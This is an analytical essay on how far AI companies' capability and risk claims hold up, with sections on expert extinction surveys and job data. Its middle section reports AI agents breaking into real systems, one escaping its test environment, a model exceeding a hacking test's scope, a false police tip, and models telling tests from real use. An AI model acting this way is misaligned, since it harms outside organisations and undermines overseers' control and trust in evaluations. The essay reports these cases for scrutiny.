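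On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI said in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and it published a much smaller version instead. The company was worried that people might use the model to write things like fake news, and did not suggest that GPT-2 might act against anyone by itself.

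A month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a for-profit arm to attract investors, so it had reason to want attention. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion. GPT-2's notoriety may have helped to bring in the money, but nobody has shown that it did.

Researchers disagreed about the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended it, arguing that before releasing a model, developers have to consider how people might misuse it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he doubted the fanfare was justified. Neither side could settle the matter by trying the full model, because OpenAI had published only a version 8% of its size. The company released a version about a quarter of the full size in May and another half the full size in August.

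*How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of OpenAI's August report on GPT-2, says that the company knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. The report also found that readers could judge GPT-2's output to be as credible as *New York Times* articles. It found no malicious use of the versions already available.

OpenAI released the full model in November 2019. According to Synced (2019), the company had learned by then, among other things, that people found the model's text convincing, that the text was hard to detect and that anyone could adapt the model for misuse. But OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it admitted it could not know about every threat.

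OpenAI therefore described the model's ability fairly, but the harm it feared did not follow. The delay could have prevented some harm before November, but no wave of GPT-2 propaganda appeared even after anyone could download the model. OpenAI also predicted that misuse would become more likely as such systems became more reliable. In May 2024 it reported that it had caught covert propagandists from Russia, China, Iran and Israel using its later, much better models, but that they had not gained much of an audience. OpenAI warned of the right danger several years early, so people who remember GPT-2 as a false alarm are partly right.

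### Claude Mythos and the missing false alarms

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said the model was so good at finding flaws in software that releasing it widely would not be safe. Instead, it gave access to a group of business partners under the name Project Glasswing. In its launch material, Anthropic cited thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about. Cal Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* describes how the columnist Thomas Friedman turned from the war with Iran to write about the model in the *New York Times*. Anthropic stood to gain publicity, as well as customers who wanted to find flaws in their own software before attackers did.

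Security specialists asked how often Mythos was wrong. A tool that marked every line of code as dangerous would find every real flaw and be useless, so a count of discoveries means little without a count of false alarms. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, security consultant Davi Ottenheimer points out that the 244-page report Anthropic published with the model contains no count of zero-days and no false-positive rate, and that it uses the word "thousands" only once, about something else.

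*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, makes a similar complaint. Anthropic had reported that outside contractors checked 198 of the model's severity ratings and agreed with 89% of them. That is a good result for rating severity, but it doesn't show how many of the model's unfiltered reports described no flaw at all. Researchers had found that similar models also reported plausible-sounding flaws in code that was already correct.

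Anthropic later published better numbers. By Ottenheimer's account, Project Glasswing had produced 23,019 findings, of which Mythos rated 6,202 as high or critical. People had checked 1,752 findings and judged 90.6% of them real, or about 1,590 flaws. Ottenheimer objects that this was only about 8% of the total. If people checked the most convincing reports first, a larger share of the rest will be wrong. But only about 2% of the unchecked findings would have to be real for the total to pass 2,000. Anthropic's claim of "thousands" was probably true by the time of this update, though Anthropic made it before publishing the evidence.

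Results varied by program. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, reported that Mythos had flagged five flaws in curl's code and that only one, a minor flaw, was real. Five reports are a tiny sample, and people had already searched curl thoroughly with other tools.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested a related skill, breaking into computer networks, rather than checking how many unknown flaws the model had found. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's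 own Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Mythos failed to finish a second simulation, modelled on industrial equipment. The networks also had no defenders, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say for sure how the model would do against strong defences. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported this as a finding that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". AISI had not tested any hardened networks, so the reassuring version overstated the evidence here.

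The failure on the industrial simulation lasted about a month. In May, a newer version of Mythos finished that simulation in three of ten attempts and the company attack in six of ten, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the company attack could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for finishing the industrial simulation, which no model had done before.

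OpenAI was close behind Anthropic. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Anthropic was right that the ability existed, but, as with GPT-2, withholding one model could only briefly keep the ability from spreading.

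Most researchers could not have run AISI's tests. AISI also got access to the later Mythos 5, but ordinary testing firms did not. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, leaves out this exception and says that nobody could independently evaluate the model because Anthropic never released it to the public. Vals AI, a testing firm, could use the public model, Claude Fable 5, but found that it refused nearly every question about biology and computer security. Safeguards against criminal use also block independent testers, so only a few organisations that Anthropic trusts can check its most alarming claims.

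### Progress, claimed too soon and then made

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left many hundreds of unsolved problems, which another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, lists on a website. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes how claims about these problems embarrassed OpenAI in October 2025. The mathematician Mark Sellke posted that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open", and had made partial progress on 11 more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved" problems.

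Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". As The Decoder explained, "open" on his website meant only that he personally didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems. Weil deleted his post.

OpenAI stood to gain much from the claim, since a model that makes discoveries is worth more than one that finds papers. But anyone could check the claim by reading the papers, and it was discredited within days. Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet". That understates what the model did, because finding solutions that a specialist had missed is useful work. Sellke had described the result accurately, but an executive exaggerated it when repeating it.

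A year later the same boast would have been much less absurd. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, refers in passing to an OpenAI model having solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has since turned the Erdős problems into a formal benchmark to check such claims properly. Bloom's site then listed 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved.

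OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's main mathematics benchmark, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25%. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and got about 10%. Both scores may have been accurate, because OpenAI had used a different version and more computing power, but customers could not buy the version OpenAI had tested.

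Models then improved so much that this gap stopped mattering. Seeing old test problems in advance could raise a model's score, but it could not help the model solve a problem that nobody had solved before, such as Navier–Stokes.

Epoch AI has also checked the claim that progress is speeding up. Three of its four measures showed an acceleration around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The fourth, which allows a model only five attempts at writing a program and no outside tools, showed none. Epoch suggests that companies had not been training models for those conditions.

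In November 2026 OpenAI released figures relevant to the same question. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss is the average of −log *p* over text it did not see in training, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always predicted correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero. Pretraining loss is the loss measured before the company trains the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

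Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this loss for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed these figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that new models assigned to the correct token rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it.

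Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that in these figures GPT-5.2 scored hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. In November 2024, when newspapers reported that pretraining was bringing smaller gains, Altman had replied "there is no wall". He was right that models would keep getting better, but the newspapers seem to have been largely right about pretraining at OpenAI. The larger GPT-4.5 did have a lower loss, but most of the improvement in those years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the company rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining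 loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of ability.

Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and that OpenAI admits its test text is short. Changing how a model divides text into tokens can also alter the loss without improving the model, but OpenAI made such a change with GPT-4o in 2024, so it can't easily explain a bend in February 2026.

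gw makes a better objection, accepting the acceleration but attributing it to OpenAI catching up. In gw's account, the company failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and used two years of research at once. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence against the idea that pretraining had plateaued, which is compatible with gw's account. The remaining question is whether loss will keep falling so fast. Anthropic's loss has been falling too, according to the curve Kaplan (2026) published on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

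Outsiders have had more trouble checking how much AI speeds up AI research, which is what Amodei and Clark worry about most. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. That is a sensible reason for secrecy, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

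Some of the public evidence may have a more ordinary explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI that writes code might explain Anthropic's speed-up, but it can't explain OpenAI's, because it was not yet good enough in 2024. Both companies may have gained from the same advance in reinforcement learning, a year apart.

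### Misbehaviour that outsiders could confirm

Companies also make claims about what their products have done wrong. Critics such as Marx think stories of rogue AI win publicity and impress investors. If they are right, we would expect the companies to publicise incidents quickly and the affected organisations to find less damage than the companies described.

| What happened in 2026 | When | When the public learned of it | Who else could confirm it |
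|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into another organisation's system | January | September 9 | The organisation affected |
| An OpenAI agent got into a Medicare statistics portal | June | September 23 | The Australian government |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | July | Hugging Face |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to a police website | July 18 | October 9 | Philadelphia police |
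| Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its instructions during a hacking test | By August | August 4 | AISI, which ran the test |

In the Australian case, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese broke the news. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the government found the agent had reached both public and non-public files. Albanese said that it did not seem to have reached any personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). But three other government systems may also have been compromised, and he complained to Altman about how long OpenAI had taken to disclose the breach (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and text messages that show delays inside the Australian government as well. A company that wanted the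 publicity would be very unlikely to let a foreign leader announce the breach three months later.

The false tip did little harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. Police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. This supports the claim in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that the incidents it covered had "minimal real-world impact". Anthropic did not name the other organisations involved, so outsiders can't easily check those cases.

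Anthropic disclosed on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. CyberScoop reports that two of them had not detected the break-ins. Without Anthropic's announcement, the public would probably never have heard of those two, and there may be others at companies that haven't looked.

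A company can also search for incidents and miss some. Anthropic found the three cases among about 141,000 test records, but missed a batch that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much wider search of 481 million records. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked most relevant and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's use of its own model to look for its models' misconduct is a little uncomfortable, though nobody could read so many records by hand.

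AISI provides the best outside evidence because it observed the behaviour in its own tests and does not sell AI. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the model's safeguards and given it internet access, so these results don't show how often this would happen in everyday use. However, the model went after real targets even though the testers had asked it to retrieve data from a simulated network.

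The incidents happened, and the companies had not invented or exaggerated the ones that outsiders could check. It is less clear what they show about AI. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reached the same conclusion as Anthropic's later prospectus, that the models were only trying to complete their tests. In all four of Anthropic's cases, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet, so it does not seem to have escaped. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI's agent got out of its test environment by itself, and The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that it spent five days breaking into other computers.

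Anthropic's models also responded differently to signs that the targets were real. According to CyberScoop, Opus 4.7 identified the targets as real and kept attacking, Mythos 5 concluded despite the signs that it was still in a simulation, and the newest model stopped. Newer models may be safer, but with one case per model, the difference could equally be due to chance.

### Abilities, dates and extinction

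We can check what a model can do now, but no current test can settle a forecast such as whether AI will kill everyone. Critics often treat everything an AI company says about the future as a single sales pitch, and so take Weil's deleted post as a reason to dismiss Hubinger's 10% estimate.

Even present abilities are becoming harder to test, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report of METR's own work in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A test that every model passes can't show which model is better, and harder tests take people a long time to write. A model may also behave differently if it detects a test. A study in METR's research notes used AI agents to examine 19 tests of how models behave and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds of test, often because a situation looked fake or a task looked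 like a trap. A reassuring result on a test of behaviour is therefore weaker evidence than it used to be.

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later this was clearly not true of the software industry, though he said in October that it was true within Anthropic. He had given a deadline but did not specify whose code he meant, which made the forecast easier to defend.

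Pachocki's latest forecast will also be hard to check. Lorica reports that he thinks AI could help bring a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, but the forecast would not be proved wrong if 2027 passed without one. Numerical trends are easier to check. METR had estimated that the length of task AI could handle was doubling every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the group's updated figures, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for more recent models. Forecasts based on the older trend would therefore have been too low.

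Forecasts of extinction are almost impossible to score, even when they have a date. If extinction happens, nobody will be left to score them, and if it doesn't, we may learn little about which forecast was better. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction by 2036 at 10% and another at 0.1%, and we initially find them equally credible. If humanity survives, the first person will have given that outcome a probability of 90% and the second 99.9%. The ratio is only 1.11 to 1 in favour of the second person, so our confidence in the second person should rise from 50% to about 53%.

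Tests can still support or weaken parts of the argument that AI could cause extinction. Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test makes it more believable that a capable system would ignore the limits people set for it. But Hubinger's 10% estimate also depends on how much more capable AI becomes and on whether people learn to control it in time, and no one can test either on a system that doesn't exist.

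## How public fear compares with expert estimates and employment data

Nobody can test a forecast of extinction, but we can compare what the public fears with what AI experts expect. The public might think the danger is greater than experts do, worry about different things, or grow more afraid while expert opinion hardly changes. We can also compare fears about jobs with employment records, which now cover several years after ChatGPT's release.

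### How likely researchers think a catastrophe is

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known figure, from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. Each person answered only some of the questions. There were 1,321 answers to the question of how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

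The mean is higher than the median because a few very high answers pull up the mean but don't affect the median, which is just the middle answer. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 63% would have exactly this median and this mean. In the survey itself, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers answered 19% or more. The typical researcher thought a catastrophe improbable, but a sizeable minority thought it a serious possibility. Quoting only one of the two figures can make the field sound calm or alarmed.

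Wording also changed the answers. Grace and colleagues asked another randomly chosen group about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control AI, and the median doubled to 10%. This looks like the conjunction fallacy seen in YouGov's polling, since losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. When respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, the median for "extremely bad" was again 5%, but the mean dropped to 9%.

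All of these numbers could have been lower if the questions had included examples of unlikely events. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on the question's wording. The effect on AI researchers was probably much smaller, because they are more used to working with probabilities.

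Only 15% of the people contacted took part. If everyone else would have answered 1%, the mean for the whole field would be about 3.3% and the median 1%. This is an extreme case. The team described the survey vaguely in the invitations so that worried researchers would not be keener to reply, and offered $50 for taking part. They looked for signs of bias and found none large enough to matter much. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

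People still mostly quote the 5% figure, and the same team has been slow to publish a newer one. When AlexChalk (2025) asked for something more recent in the forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, Grace replied that the results of a 2024 round "should be out soon".

### Newer panels, and what they mean by catastrophe

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people who had made unusually accurate predictions in the past) forecast threats to humanity. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, according to Hadshar, who wrote about the results with the institute. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

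Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also surveyed a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The panel had 339 experts when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's estimates, from May and June 2026, of the chance that by 2100 AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert puts that chance at 2% if AI is still no more than a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The chance of extinction must be lower, since such a catastrophe could leave survivors.

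Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) report estimates that look far worse in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They questioned 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. For 18 of the 24 risks listed, the experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as they were.

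But a catastrophe in this study could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something like democracy, so a cyberattack that killed no one could qualify. The study therefore doesn't contradict the 2026 panel, whose median expert gave only a 1% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2030, even with rapid progress. Saeri and colleagues also reported averages, which a few very worried people can raise, and they caution that the numbers are expert beliefs, not measured frequencies.

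| Survey | What would have to happen | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction | 2100 | Experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
| 2022 tournament | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.13% |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No date | Researchers 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | Late 2030 | Experts 21.5% (mean) |
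| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | Experts 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

### Is the public more afraid than the experts?

A person who accepts the researchers' median of 5% can reasonably be very concerned, just as a patient would worry about an operation with a one in 20 chance of killing them. The public thinks about AI in a similar way when asked about priorities. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which people can believe without thinking extinction is likely. Professional risk managers are often stricter. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic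 by 2030, Experts Warn* points out that many official frameworks call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable".

Roughly two in five Americans tell YouGov that they are concerned about AI ending humanity, which is consistent with the researchers' estimates, but calling extinction likely conflicts with most of those estimates. "Likely" normally means a chance of more than half, and only one researcher in ten gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 25% chance. At most a tenth of them can therefore have thought it likely when they answered that question. The share of the public who called it likely was 27% in The Argument's poll of voters and 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll. In *Politico*'s September poll, which The Express Tribune reported, 17% called the risk that AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", a view with very little support among researchers.

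We can't tell whether the people who called the risk "moderate" agree with the experts, because pollsters rarely ask for a number.

When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the public for numbers, the median answer was a 35% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% among experts. An event that destroyed humanity would meet that threshold, so if the public thought AI would probably destroy humanity in the next few decades, its answer should have been much higher.

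Part of the difference may arise because the institute's public panel is more hopeful than most Americans. In an earlier wave, 42% of the public panel expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. Only 18% of Annenberg's respondents had said so about the next ten years, although Annenberg also offered a middle answer. People may also give a lower answer when asked for a number than when asked whether they agree with a frightening sentence.

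The experts the public hears from are more worried than the median researcher. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI "turns out catastrophic". It also gives the wording of Amodei's 10–25% estimate, which was the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation, not necessarily of everyone dying.

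These people are not outliers. Even in 2023, between 41% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or severe disempowerment, depending on how the question was worded. But a researcher who answered 1% is unlikely to make the news, so people who follow the subject through headlines will probably think the typical estimate is higher than it is.

### Where experts and the public worry about different things

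In a comparison published in 2025, Pew put many of the same questions to about 1,000 AI experts and more than 5,000 American adults. Eileen Yam discussed the results with 80,000 Hours. The groups differed most about work and the economy. Among the experts, 73% expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the public, and 69% expected it to be good for the economy, compared with 21%. 76% of experts expected AI to benefit them personally, and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, 24% expected benefit, 43% expected harm, and a third were not sure.

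Experts can expect AI to improve how people do their jobs and also expect there to be fewer jobs. AI might make an accountant's day more pleasant, for example, while firms employ fewer accountants. When Pew asked about the number of jobs instead, the gap was smaller: 64% of the public expected fewer, compared with 39% of the experts. Saeri and colleagues' panel also rated inequality and unemployment as one of only five risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies took practical steps to reduce the danger.

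Personal circumstances may explain some of the difference between expert and public views. An AI researcher with scarce skills has good reason to expect to benefit from AI, while a call-centre worker has less reason to, and both could be right about their own futures.

Experts and the public agree on some subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68% of experts and 67% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. Pew's respondents included this harm in what they feared most when they explained AI's risks in their own words, so the experts can't dismiss that fear as ignorance. The groups disagree about the other part of the fear, the loss of mental abilities. Among experts, 73% thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public. Yam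 noted that both groups also distrust companies and governments as overseers of AI.

Both groups also worry about false information and authoritarian control. Grace and colleagues listed 11 possible problems, and 86% of researchers thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other problem. The share for rulers using AI to control their populations was 73%. Crime figures give some support to the public's fear of scams. Losses from cyber-enabled crime reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, though the total includes a great deal of crime that has nothing to do with AI. The institute's experts expect these losses to reach $46 billion by 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses quickly.

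In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers nevertheless said that people's concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. They may have been right about the reasons people give for their concerns, but 70% of researchers also wanted society to put more effort into making AI safe.

The public can agree with researchers about the facts and still want more caution. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when AI systems would be able to feel and perceive things. The two groups gave similar forecasts, but 66% of the public wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, compared with 41% of the researchers. This is a narrow and unusual subject, but the result shows that the public's greater caution doesn't have to come from knowing less. People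 who build something may accept more risk from it than people who will have to live with the result.

### Job fears and the employment figures of 2026

Most of Pew's experts gave their views before there was much employment data. Economists have since compared occupations by how much of their work AI could do, which they call exposure. A weak economy should reduce hiring in exposed and unexposed occupations alike, so a larger fall in hiring in exposed occupations since late 2022 would make AI a more plausible cause.

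Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found the clearest sign of an effect. In an August 2026 paper whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", they reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed American jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Most workers are much older, so overall employment can stay healthy despite a large loss in this group.

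The Banque de France, the French central bank, found a similar but weaker pattern in *Generative AI* (2026). Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but total employment in the exposed occupations had not discernibly fallen. An employer can stop recruiting graduates long before its workforce shrinks noticeably, because new recruits are only a small part of it. If employers are doing this, total employment will be one of the last figures to fall.

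Statistics Canada's results are more reassuring about AI. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026) reports that the agency found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Something other than AI must explain at least that part of the decline, and it may have contributed to the decline in exposed jobs too.

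In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, an American labour-market research group, and an organisation called RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The two groups attribute the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, and suggest AI as a possible cause.

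An estimate of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. Employers hired a lot of office staff as the pandemic eased, and borrowing then became much more expensive, so white-collar hiring might have slowed after 2022 even without chatbots. The American, French and Canadian studies can't completely rule out these causes, because the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming, had often expanded fastest.

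On this evidence, young people who want office jobs have the best reason to be afraid. This fits the polls reasonably well, since expectations of job losses and general concern about AI have both risen sharply among Americans under 30. The evidence gives less support to the fears of people who expect AI to take a job they already have. According to the Burning Glass Institute's figures, the United States had about 3.7 million more jobs than in April 2023, and employers had mostly kept their existing office workers.

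But most Americans surveyed by Pew expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and three or four years of employment data can't show that they are wrong. Nor can the data rule out Amodei's forecast of 10–20% unemployment by 2030. The studies suggest that mass unemployment has not begun, but that there is already some reason to worry.

### Whether fear rose when the experts changed their minds

If public fear followed technical assessments, it should have risen when experts became more worried. Pew's measure of public concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, the date by which researchers saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, according to a 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues and a similar one 14 months later.

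Experts' estimates of the danger did not rise along with public concern. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5% both times, while the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the change in the mean has a margin of error of nearly four points. A small rise is possible, but it would be much smaller than the rise in public concern. On the question about AI's long-term effects, the share who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

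In 2023, both the public and researchers noticed that AI was arriving sooner than expected, but only the public became more worried. Researchers had presumably already taken the danger into account, while many other people were thinking about it for the first time.

More recently, experts' views have changed more than the public's. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards; 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity; and 9 is a technology of the millennium, like agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

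The scale measures importance rather than harm, so these results don't show that the experts became more afraid. The results show that the public was either slow to notice how much AI was improving or not impressed by it. Pew's measure of concern rose by only two points in the same period.

Expert worry probably rose later in 2026. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano saying in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". That is one person's view, but in November *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most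 optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% preferred faster progress.

The surveys used different questions and probably reached different kinds of researchers, so the true change may be smaller than it looks. Even so, researchers' views on the speed of AI development seem to have moved closer to the public's. In September, 64% of the public told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

### Whether experts are a good standard

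All of these comparisons assume that expert opinion is worth matching, but experts disagree so much that some of them must be badly wrong. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. The same study found that many skilled AI researchers knew little about the main ideas in AI safety.

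Many experts also earn their living from AI. Yam made this point about Pew's sample, and her interviewer added that people who thought AI would do harm might not have gone into the field. That would make experts as a group too optimistic, especially about jobs and the economy. But people who specialise in AI safety often chose the work because they were already worried. Nobody knows how far the two biases cancel out, and the balance will vary between surveys depending on whom the researchers invite.

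Superforecasters are a useful comparison because they don't need to have worked in AI. In the 2022 tournament, their median estimate of extinction by AI was about an eighth of the experts'. Even the researchers' 5% would be too high if superforecasters were the better judges, but there is no sign so far that they are. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions settled by the middle of 2025 and found them about equally accurate. Skill at predicting the next three years may also not carry over to the rest of the century.

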